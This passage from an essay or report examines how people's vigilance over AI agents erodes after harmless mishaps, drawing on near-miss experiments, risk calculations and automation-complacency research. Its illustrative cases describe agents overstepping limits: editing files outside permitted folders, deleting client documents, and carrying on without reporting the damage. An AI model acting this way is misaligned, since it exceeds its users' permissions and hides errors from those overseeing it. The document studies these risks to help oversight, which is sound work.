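Willison questions whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes real economic harm that makes headlines. This fits Starbuck and Milliken's view that organisations stop fine-tuning only after a serious failure. Even a serious failure may not be enough. NASA changed its procedures and structure after the Challenger disaster, but before Columbia was lost it had again come to accept warning signs as normal, this time from a different part. An organisation may learn about the part that failed, such as Challenger's O-rings, without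 changing how it treats the next ambiguous warning.

Rehberger's argument remains an analogy. To test it, researchers would need to follow companies over time and compare the rules each company set for its agents with what it later tolerated. More use of auto-approve would not be enough to confirm the argument, since it could also mean that the agents had become more reliable.

### Software teams and lone users

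A software team has most of the conditions the theory requires. It may have written rules about what agents can touch, a review before new code goes live, and deadlines that make both inconvenient to follow. Before software companies had agents, Luu (2015) argued in *Normalization of deviance* that the process was already common in them. He describes one otherwise pleasant employer that lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year, which people there thought perfectly normal. His evidence is anecdotal, so it illustrates the process but doesn't show how common it is.

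Suppose the programmer working on the payments service is on a team that forbids agents to edit anything outside the folder named in the task. An agent changes a configuration file elsewhere, the tests pass, and the reviewer lets the change through because a release is due. After several such cases, the team amends the rule to allow edits to configuration files outside the folder if the tests pass. Later an agent changes a configuration file that controls who can log in. The tests pass, so the edit complies with the new rule. A new colleague who reads the rule can't tell that this permission began as an exception.

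This example is invented, but each step has a counterpart at NASA. It suggests that a team could intervene by keeping the original rule and recording every exception to it, so that someone could later count the exceptions and check whether anyone had established that they were safe. Records alone would not be enough, since NASA had extensive records of O-ring damage. The team would also need someone with the time and authority to act on its records.

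Vaughan's account fits a lone user less well, because it describes an organisational process in which people persuade one another, formal decisions set precedents and information loses detail as it moves upwards. Someone using an agent at home has no launch review, no colleagues to persuade and often no written standard, so their limits can shift without any decision to change them. A user who once objected to stray edits and now accepts them may not remember having been stricter.

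Parts of the theory apply to individual users of AI agents. The user may have a deadline, the signals are often ambiguous, and serious harm may take a long time to appear. A user who reads only the agent's summary is also in a position similar to that of NASA's senior officials, who relied on an account prepared by the people whose work they were reviewing. But a lone user can change course at once, without overturning years of official decisions. And if the user stops noticing permission prompts, that is habituation, which doesn't depend on the user having a standard.

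The term "normalization of deviance" is therefore best kept for groups that have demonstrably relaxed a shared standard. It may well apply to companies that build agents or have teams that use them. For people working alone, experiments on how individuals respond to near misses are more direct evidence than the history of NASA.

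## When does a near miss reassure people, and when does it alarm them?

In a series of experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University found that a near miss usually makes people bolder, but can make them more careful if they see how close they came to harm. People who come through a near miss learn both that something dangerous happened and that it did no harm, and the experiments tested which of these facts they act on.

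### Treating a lucky escape as a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first had participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rate the manager. Some participants were students, and others were NASA employees or contractors. Both groups rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and lower only after a failure.

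The near miss differed from the failure only by chance, so participants were crediting the manager for something outside the manager's control. People who worked at NASA did the same. Dillon and Tinsley call this a lost opportunity to learn, because a manager who gets full credit for a lucky escape has little reason to ask what went wrong, as happened with the damaged O-rings before Challenger.

People may rate a lucky manager highly without taking more risks themselves, so a second set of studies tested people's own choices. In one of them, described in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, students entered a vehicle's operations day by day. They also saw estimates of damage to its wheels and an explanation of how they would be paid. Every participant saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. People who had the near-miss information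 tended to choose the riskier option.

### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that Bayesian updating did not account for the results. Under that explanation, people would have taken the success of earlier missions as evidence that the danger was smaller than the failure data suggested. People with near-miss information did feel safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely a failure was.

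Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk, which is the statistical probability of failure, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. After one lucky escape, a person might still correctly say that a step fails 3% of the time but feel much less worried about it. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that felt risk comes from association, as memory connects the situation with a good outcome, while calculated risk comes from applying rules.

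Dillon, in *Close encounters*, a later summary of the research, is more specific about what changes. Risk depends on how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In its simplest form this is

*R* = *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability of the event and *L* is the loss if it happens. Dillon believes that a harmless near miss mainly lowers people's sense of *L*. Someone whose house came through a hurricane may think the next one just as likely to arrive, but picture it doing less damage.

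Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, points instead to base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of the case in front of them. Under either explanation, a person can know the odds and still act as though they had improved. A survey that asked users how often their agent goes wrong could therefore miss the change in their behavior entirely.

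### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

Near misses can also reassure people about natural hazards. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less inclined to buy flood insurance or evacuate. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

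The same three researchers then found a way to counter the effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compares two ways of understanding a near miss. People see a resilient near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and a vulnerable near miss as one that almost did. The settings were a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Participants had varying amounts of real experience with such hazards.

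People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazard and did less to protect themselves. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This pattern held across settings and levels of expertise.

Often the event allows both readings. In Dillon's example, a house escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand. The owner could truthfully say that the house came through a mudslide undamaged, which makes it sound strong, or that only a few trees kept the mud out, which makes it sound lucky.

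Calling this a difference in description slightly understates it. By Dillon's account, a vulnerable near miss highlights the harm that the event could have caused, which the resilient version leaves out. People who respond to it may simply be using a relevant fact. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that wording alone sways people. It better supports the conclusion that people don't think of the possible harm when the description omits it.

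Dillon says that people given the vulnerable version are more likely to take precautions than people given the resilient version. That could be true even if the vulnerable version only cancelled the false reassurance and left people as careful as they were before. The comparison doesn't show whether a near miss can make people more careful than if it had never happened, which matters more to anybody hoping that small mishaps will teach caution.

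### How people respond to real hurricanes, fires and accidents

In 1996, people on the South Carolina coast evacuated for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) examined whether the first evacuation had made people less willing to leave for the second. Dillon reports that they found no such effect. Having left unnecessarily for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

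This doesn't contradict the experiments outright, because a false alarm gives people a reason to distrust the warning, whereas a near miss gives them a reason to think the hazard is mild. The residents who left for Bertha had also gone to the trouble and expense of evacuating, rather than ignoring a danger and escaping harm. Still, the study shows that a harmless outcome doesn't always make people less cautious in real decisions.

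*Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of the idea that people tire of protecting themselves, is less encouraging. It notes many reports that fewer people comply with evacuation orders for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides after several false alarms. The review adds that people may simply be tired, because evacuating is exhausting. A family that stays home the fourth time may think the storm is as dangerous as ever but be too tired to evacuate again. Similarly, a user who stops reading an agent's diffs may be tired of reading them, whatever they think of the risk.

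Florida's 2004 hurricanes produced both reactions. In a University of Central Florida survey described in *Hurricanes* (2005), emergency managers said that the earlier storms had made residents more aware of the danger, but that some had also grown weary and complacent. Thirty-one per cent of the managers reported that many residents ignored orders to leave before Hurricane Jeanne, which followed three others. The same percentage reported this for Charley, the first of the four, so their reports don't show that defiance increased between those two storms. These are officials' impressions, and many of the residents had suffered real damage rather than a near miss.

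*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared residents' views before and after a nearby wildfire and found that the two reactions can occur together. Residents' sense of risk fell significantly, yet they became more likely to say they would take nine measures against fire. Some of the fall may have been reasonable, since land that has just burned has less left to burn. The increase in planned measures is harder to reconcile with Dillon and Tinsley's account, in which feeling safer leads people to take more risk. However, plans made soon after a fire may not last.

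Research on farm accidents is just as divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier work in which some farmers became more averse to risk after a near miss. Others came to think that a severe injury was unlikely and that they could control the situation. The review cites three studies for both reactions, so results seem to vary within studies as well as between them. It also cites some evidence that the caution fades with time.

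### Which near misses do professionals take seriously?

Airlines routinely collect reports of near misses, so they are well placed to learn from them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US commercial airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016). According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious.

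"Obvious" here largely meant familiar. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines closely examined near misses such as fire on board and ice on the wings, because both had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to an aircraft rolling along the runway when it should have been standing still, which had not yet caused an accident. Peter Madsen, who led the study, said that airlines still pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

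In the laboratory experiments, the researchers decided whether participants would see a near miss as resilient or vulnerable, but airlines had to decide for themselves. They seem to have relied on whether they already knew of a disaster that began the same way. New kinds of failure will tend to look harmless by that standard. Because AI agents are new, many of their mishaps have no well-known disaster for users to compare them with.

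People may also fail to act on a near miss for reasons that have little to do with feeling safe. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses and found that only 33% recognised a near miss. Another 42% called it a hazard, 17% an adverse event and 8% a sentinel event, the term for the gravest incidents, so most of those who misclassified it did not think it trivial. Yet 50.7% of the nurses said they rarely or never reported near misses. Management can change this to some extent. According to Design World, Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

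### Near misses in a simulated village

Most of the experiments describe a near miss to people who did not experience it. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) instead let people experience disasters and near misses in a simple computer game. They pooled seven experiments with 841 undergraduates in Australia and Britain, who each chose a house to live in across 400 rounds.

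One village was safe, and the other two paid more in an ordinary round but suffered disasters. In the first risky village, disasters came in 1% of rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the second they came in 10% of rounds and hit 9% of the houses. The risk to any one house was therefore the same:

0.01 × 0.90 = 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009, or 0.9% per round.

The screen displayed these odds throughout, so participants could not learn anything new about them from a near miss. In a near miss, a disaster blackened other houses in the participant's village but not their own. The researchers then measured how much more likely people were to move house in the next round, even though they lost points by moving.

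| What happened | Rise in moving, rare large disasters | Rise in moving, frequent small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own house was hit | 53 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| Other houses in the village were hit | 14 points | 8 points |
| A different village was hit | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Near misses slightly alarmed people in this study, although Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests they would be reassuring. The blackened houses may explain the difference. Participants who could see their neighbours' losses were in something like a vulnerable near miss, even without being told so.

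Moving to another house in the same village, however, did not change the odds of being hit. After their first direct hit in the village with frequent small disasters, 37% of participants stayed in the same house and another 35% moved to a different one in the same village. Only 21% went to the safe village. Those who went there often came back, and 261 participants had their houses hit at least three times. Coming back was not always a mistake, because for half the game the safe village was no better on average than the other two.

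People also left more readily after a rare large disaster than after a frequent small one. After a first hit, 52% abandoned the village with large disasters, compared with 28% in the village with small ones. Participants who were hit lost the same number of points in either village, but a large disaster also hit more of their neighbours. The comparison therefore suggests that people react less to an isolated loss than to a shared one, not that they get used to small harms. An agent user who loses a file is closer to the isolated case, because the loss doesn't normally affect other users.

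These studies measure choices, but vigilance also includes how well a person spots trouble. The psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska came closer to testing that in a driving simulator. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss*, volunteers who had just had a near miss in busy city traffic were almost three times as likely to crash in a dangerous situation as those who had not. A driver who has just been frightened may well intend to be careful but still drive less safely for a while.

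### A deleted folder, described in two ways

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out some old drafts, and it deletes a whole folder of client documents, which the user then restores from a backup. When telling a colleague about the deletion, the user could say that the backup restored everything within five minutes, or that a week's work would have been lost if the backup had not run an hour before the deletion.

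If people respond to agents as Tinsley and colleagues' participants responded to storms and oil rigs, they will tend to leave the agent's access unchanged after the first account. They are more likely to restrict what the agent can delete, or check which folders the backup covers, after the second.

As in the payments case, which account is correct depends on whether a safeguard or luck limited the harm. A user who has never looked at the backup settings may not know which it was, and a successful restoration feels the same either way.

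The first description a user reads may also come from the agent. A message saying that the folder is back and no data was lost would be accurate, and it would present the event as a resilient near miss. Many users don't get any such message, since in most of the file-damage cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

Agent users may be harder to reassure than people facing hurricanes. A deleted folder shows that the agent will delete things it should have left alone, whereas a storm that misses a town doesn't show residents that storms are more common than they had thought. The user may lower their estimate of *L* because recovery was easy, but raise their estimate of *p* because the agent has now made the mistake once. The experiments provide little evidence about which change would have the larger effect. In the one that compared groups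 with and without near-miss information, both groups had the same failure data, so near misses were not the only evidence of how often things went wrong.

Unlike a hurricane, an agent also behaves differently depending on what its user does. The user can forbid deletions or remove its access to a folder, and the vendor may replace the model next month with one that makes different mistakes. These changes can help the user. But reassurance can also be more dangerous than it is with a storm, because a user who relaxes may give the agent larger jobs and access to more important folders, so that the next deletion does more damage than the last.

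Precautions also take less effort in a hypothetical scenario. A participant who says they would evacuate doesn't have to pack a car, whereas an agent user who decides to approve every deletion has to keep doing so every working day. The experiments with hypothetical hazards may therefore exaggerate how much a vulnerable description changes what people do, particularly after the first week.

Those experiments also do not follow anyone through a long run of mishaps. After restoring a tenth folder, a user may struggle to keep believing that each mishap was almost a disaster. Whether it would be wrong to stop believing this depends on how much the user can learn about the eleventh mishap from ten harmless ones.

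## Is it a mistake to relax after many harmless mishaps?

A user who has restored ten deleted folders without losing anything might reasonably decide to check less, because checking takes time and most checks find no problems. Whether this is a mistake depends on what further checks would prevent, which the user can only partly infer from harmless mishaps.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

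*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action would cause serious harm, *d* is the chance that the check would catch it in time, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of checking. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and do not describe any real agent.

Suppose each action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a $2,000 loss. An unchecked action then costs the user 10 cents on average. Reading the permission prompt takes three seconds, which is worth 5 cents to someone who earns $60 an hour. An attentive user who catches 90% of harmful actions saves 9 cents per check on average, which is more than the check costs. A user who catches only 13.6%, a rate taken from research on how people check agents, saves about 1.4 cents, which is less than the check costs. Checking breaks even at a detection rate of 50%.

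The inattentive user is therefore right to stop making that check. This is an odd defence of relaxing, though, because it depends on the user checking badly, and the same user could gain more by reading properly than by skipping the check.

The user also doesn't have to treat every action alike. Suppose that half of the total risk comes from 50 actions in every 1,000, such as those that delete files or send messages. Each of these 50 then has an expected cost of $1, and an attentive check saves 90 cents. The other 950 have an expected cost of just over 5 cents each, so an attentive check saves slightly less than it costs. A user who calibrates by skipping those 950 prompts and reading the other 50 with care is better off than one who reads all 1,000 with equal care.

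Harmless mishaps can justify relaxing if they show that *L* is small. Someone who has restored a folder from a backup ten times has good evidence that the backup works, and can worry less about deletions in that folder. That evidence does not apply to folders outside the backup, or to emails.

The formula also treats a loss of $2,000 as no worse than 2,000 losses of $1, which is wrong for someone who could not afford the larger loss. And users may count only their own losses. If an agent sends a client's records to a stranger, most of the harm falls on the client, who had no say in how carefully the user checked the agent's work.

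### What a clean record can rule out

The hardest quantity to learn from experience is *p*. If each action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that 1,000 unchecked actions all pass without it is

(1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.951.

About 95% of users would therefore reach their thousandth action without harm. If the risk were ten times as high, about 61% still would. But the two risks call for different behaviour. At the higher risk, even the inattentive check from the example above would be worthwhile. A user who has seen 1,000 harmless actions has only weak evidence about which risk they face.

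Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a new policy that has harmed none of 100 patients, where the risk could still be as high as 3%.

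The rule estimates the value of *p* above which a clean run would be surprising, meaning it would have less than a 5% chance of happening. At that value, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* is about 3.

For the agent user, 1,000 harmless actions are consistent with a risk as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 60 times the figure in the example. The attentive check is worthwhile unless the risk is below 1 in 36,000. To rule out a higher risk from experience alone, the user would need 108,000 actions without serious harm, which would take more than two years at 200 actions per working day.

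The calculation assumes that every action carries the same risk throughout. That would hold for few users over two years, since vendors replace their models and users give agents larger jobs. An agent's record on small edits is little evidence of how it will behave in the first week it can make payments.

Still, 3/*n* is an upper limit on the risk, not a best guess. A user may have other reasons to think the risk is low, such as a vendor's figures covering millions of similar actions, and it would be a mistake to ignore them. The rule shows only that a personal record of no disasters is too short to be strong evidence by itself.

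### What harmless overreach is evidence of

The rule of three also counts only serious harm, so it gives the same answer for 1,000 flawless actions as for 1,000 actions that included ten stray edits. A user who remembers the stray edits has more information and can use it by applying Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds a person gave to a belief beforehand by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

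Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that their setup is unsafe, meaning that the agent tends to ignore limits and can access things it could ruin. The chance of noticing a minor overreach in a given week is 0.5 if the setup is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. The chance that the week passes without serious harm is 0.95 if the setup is unsafe and 0.999 if it is safe. One week, the agent edits a file it should have left alone, and the user restores it.

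| What the user counts as evidence | Probability if unsafe | Probability if safe | Belief that the setup is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor overreach | 0.5 | 0.1 | Rises from 10% to about 36% |
| No serious harm | 0.95 | 0.999 | Falls from 10% to about 9.6% |
| Both | 0.475 | 0.0999 | Rises from 10% to about 35% |

For the overreach alone, the calculation is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.36.

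The last row assumes that, within each type of setup, overreach and serious harm occur independently. A user who records only that nothing bad happened that week becomes slightly more relaxed, while one who records the stray edit becomes much more worried. Both reason correctly from what they recorded, but the first leaves out nearly all of the week's information. The near-miss experiments suggest that people often do this when nothing draws their attention to how close they came to harm.

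Bayes' rule can also justify relaxing again. Each week without any overreach lowers the user's suspicion, from 36% to 24%, then 15%, then 9%, so three such weeks are enough to undo the increase caused by one stray edit. A user who looked only for serious harm would need about 32 harmless weeks to undo it.

But a user can only know that a week was clean by checking. If they check so lightly that they notice overreach in only a fifth of the weeks when it happens, an apparently clean week is much weaker evidence, and it takes about 19 of them to offset the stray edit. Someone who relaxes, notices fewer problems as a result, and takes that as proof that relaxing was right is giving those weeks too much weight.

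This reasoning depends on the assumption that overreach is five times as likely in an unsafe setup as in a safe one. If agents overreached equally often in both, a user could learn nothing about the risk of serious harm from a stray edit. The programmer in the payments case who had always assumed that agents stray now and then might believe this, and if so would be consistent in changing nothing.

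### How people learn about rare losses

Few users calculate any of this. Psychologists who study what people do instead distinguish between "decisions from description", in which people read the possible outcomes and their odds, and "decisions from experience", in which they learn about them by seeing what happens. People often choose differently in the two situations, a difference called the description-experience gap.

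In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues demonstrated the gap with 100 students in Israel. Half read a description of each pair of options. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then made one choice for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, so the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons.

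The students had sampled very little, typically pressing each button about seven times. An outcome that occurs 10% of the time has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven tries. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied then took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. This reduces the influence of rare events, because they are seldom among the latest outcomes a person has seen.

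One objection is that these students had been lucky in their samples and chose sensibly given what they saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this argument to Fox and Hadar and reply that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. The objection matters for agent users because someone who has never seen a serious loss is uninformed rather than irrational.

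Better evidence against the objection comes from people who had seen the losses. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had 24 students choose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. After every choice, the students saw the outcomes of both options. In the second half, they estimated the chance of the large loss at 27% on average, when it had occurred about 16% of the time. They still took the gamble in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the chance of the large loss but chose as though it were small.

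Over the whole experiment, students took the gamble 77% of the time after a harmless round and 56% of the time after the large loss. A loss briefly made them more cautious, even though they thought another was less likely just after one had occurred.

The two options in that experiment were equally good on average, so the students lost nothing on average by gambling. In an earlier study by Barron and Erev (2003), whose results Barron and Yechiam report, people chose in each of 400 rounds between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. They gambled 60% of the time, although the gamble was slightly worse on average. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found the same tendency when the rare loss was extreme, and its participants chose the risky option 79% of the time. These experiments are good evidence that experience pushes people towards gambling on a rare loss,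 but they reveal little about how much people lose as a result, because researchers usually make the options nearly equal on average.

### Why people stop making useful checks

An experiment by Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, comes closer to the position of someone facing a permission prompt. In each of 100 rounds, 48 participants could accept a product at once or check it first. Checking cost 1 point. In 10% of rounds it prevented a loss of 11 points, and in the rest it achieved nothing. In terms of the formula,

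*p* × *d* × *L* = 0.1 × 1 × 11 = 1.1 points,

which is slightly more than the cost of 1 point, so the best policy was to check every time. Participants had to discover this from the results, which included what the other choice would have paid.

In the first round 71% of them checked, but this fell to 54% in the second and 23% in the third, so two rounds of feedback undid their initial caution. The average over all 100 rounds was 41%.

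Roth and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which a person recalls between one and nine past rounds at random and picks whichever option did better in them. Someone who recalls five rounds will see no instance of a 10% event about 59% of the time, and checking then looks like a waste. Under this model, people would check in 34% of rounds, which is close to the observed rate. At a risk of 1 in 20,000, hardly any users would recall a session with a serious loss.

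Another of their experiments separated the average benefit of checking from how often checking was the best choice. At first, participants checked in only about 18% of rounds. Cutting the cost of a check to a fifth raised this to 27%, while adding a small bonus for checking instead raised it to 60%. Both changes made checking equally valuable on average, but with the bonus, checking was the best choice in three quarters of rounds, whereas with the lower cost, some other choice would always have turned out better.

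Catching a minor mishap rewards the user for checking, so an agent that often makes small, visible mistakes might keep its user checking, while one that works perfectly until it destroys something would not. But the reward is slight if the mistake takes only a moment to undo. Catching a stray edit that would have broken the build gives the user a reason to keep checking, but catching one that would have made no difference may only add to the impression that checking is pointless. The experiment used abstract points, so it can't show which kind of mishap is more common or how strongly either affects users.

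People abandon precautions outside the laboratory too. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which they could remove to deter theft. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) describes a study of these owners by Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006), which found that most had stopped removing the panel after only two weeks.

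Whether those drivers were wrong to stop removing the panel depends on how often thieves broke into cars where they parked. Removing it every time they left the car was a nuisance and perhaps never worth the trouble, but in that case they should not have paid extra for a radio with a removable panel. Two weeks without a theft is almost no evidence about the risk of theft, so they had mainly learned how tiresome the precaution was, which is a legitimate reason to raise *c*. A user who turns on auto-approve after two weeks may likewise have learned more about how annoying the prompts are than about how safe the agent is.

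The description-experience gap also gives some justification for relaxing. People who have only read about a rare danger tend to give it too much weight. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of new parents who know about vaccines only from websites about severe reactions, and who may decide against vaccinating their child. Similarly, someone who has read about an agent wiping a database may check far too much when they start using one. Some relaxation would correct that error, though nothing in the experiments suggests that people stop relaxing at the right point.

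Working in a team also changes the calculation. Plonsky and colleagues describe a game in which four players each chose between a reckless option, which gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, and a responsible one, which was safe only if nobody else was reckless. The players knew all the odds and made the reckless choice 91% of the time. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it looks, because once one player was reckless, the others could no longer protect themselves and were worse off being careful than joining in. Programmers who share a codebase may be in a similar position. If one of them lets an agent publish unreviewed changes, the others get less protection from their own careful reviews.

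### Do small incidents predict large ones?

The assumption that overreach is more common in unsafe setups resembles an old and disputed idea in industrial safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that a company could prevent serious injuries by reducing minor ones.

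Agent mishaps also form a triangle. In the coding logs of Tang and colleagues, for each episode of damage that was hard to reverse, there were about 120 episodes of easily reversed damage and 1,300 that resulted only in lost effort or trust. But almost any collection of incidents has this shape, because mild incidents are more common than grave ones. The shape doesn't show that mild incidents lead to grave ones, or that preventing mild incidents will prevent grave ones. For example, eliminating paper cuts in an office wouldn't make falls on the stairs less likely.

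The safety specialist Fred Manuele, a critic of Heinrich, noted that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records have not survived. He also argued that serious injuries often have causes that minor ones lack. A standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people after a tower overfilled with fuel. An independent panel chaired by James Baker found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Those rates counted injuries such as slips and cuts, which were a poor guide to the risk of a tower overfilling.

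Heinrich's idea is defensible only in a narrower form, that small incidents help predict large ones when both have the same causes. In the payments case, the agent treated a written limit as optional, and no technical barrier stopped it. The same two causes could lead an agent to delete a live database, so the stray edit is a real warning. When an agent flatters its user or gets stuck in a loop, we probably learn much less about that danger. Serious harm can also occur without a milder incident first, as in a prompt injection attack.

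A single cause can also defeat several safeguards at once. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives the example of a clinic that adds a second physicist to check each plan. If the clinic is overworked, both physicists are under the same time pressure and may miss the same item. Similarly, a tired user who skims the permission prompt will probably skim the diff as well, so the two checks offer less protection than two independent ones would. According to the review, people also rarely notice that the main safeguard failed when a backup prevents the accident. A user can therefore recover work from version history many times without learning how often the agent ignored its limits.

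The ten restored folders in the earlier example are evidence that the backup works. But if the agent deleted them because it interprets "clean up" as permission to remove anything old, they are also evidence that it will do so again. The user can safely relax about folders that the backup covers. It would be a mistake to relax about the agent's access to everything else, because the next folder it deletes may be the only copy.

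## Does seeing automation fail make people watch it more closely?

People who have seen an automated system fail usually check it more carefully afterwards, but mainly for the kind of failure they saw. Some stop relying on the system instead, while in one experiment people followed a robot that had misled them minutes earlier. Psychologists have studied this in people who supervise autopilots, fault-finding software, robots and cars. Their situation is closer to an agent user's than that of someone facing a hurricane or a gamble is, because they watch a machine act and can often step in when it goes wrong.

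### Complacency, automation bias and how to measure them

A pilot with automation complacency relies on the autopilot and stops looking at the instruments, so the pilot may not notice when the autopilot stops holding altitude. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It produces omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because no alarm sounded, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Someone using an AI agent makes an omission error by missing a stray edit that the agent's summary left out, and a commission error by approving a harmful command because the agent proposed it.

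Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they design tasks in which people must click to see information. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to arrange the repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed on screen for 10 seconds. The researchers measured complacency by counting how many of the necessary readings each person opened. They then had the aid give a wrong diagnosis to see who would accept it.

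### Why people stop watching steady automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

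After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. This was true of both good and poor automation in the constant group, so it seems people can get used to a machine that fails at a steady rate. Users might therefore come to find an agent that strays about once a day as unremarkable as one that hardly ever strays, while a sudden run of mishaps might get their attention.

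When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy to see, and people missed them because they were busy steering and managing fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found automation bias in teams and judged that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

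People delegate tasks to an agent so that they can do something else, so they are nearly always in the same position as the busy participants.

### What one early failure does

Reichenbach and colleagues trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to find and repair faults by hand before introducing the diagnostic aid. They told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. The aid then gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Later, it gave every student a wrong diagnosis after five or 20 correct ones.

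Nine (about 20%) of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Both groups had heard the same warning, so seeing the aid fail had an effect that the warning alone did not.

The early failure resembled a minor agent mishap in that it did no lasting harm. If a student accepted the wrong diagnosis, the repair didn't work, the warning light stayed red, and the student had to run the affected system by hand until they found the real fault. Nobody could overlook this, whereas many agent mishaps are less obvious.

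To see how long the effect lasted, the researchers compared the students who had worked through all 20 correct diagnoses. Those who had experienced an early failure opened an average of 97.4% of the readings they needed, while the others opened 92.0%. The difference persisted for the whole two hours. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but people still checked almost everything after it had recovered. Users who report in a survey that they trust their agent again after a mishap may therefore still be checking its work.

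Trust also fell less after a second failure than after the first. If that holds for agents, the tenth mishap may hardly change a user's trust in the agent. The session ended after the second failure, so the experiment could not show whether that failure affected checking.

Two hours is also short compared with the months people spend using an agent. Among the students who saw the automation fail early, none of the 22 who saw five correct diagnoses accepted the final wrong one, compared with two of the 22 who saw 20 correct diagnoses. Those numbers are too small to show whether the effect of the early failure was fading.

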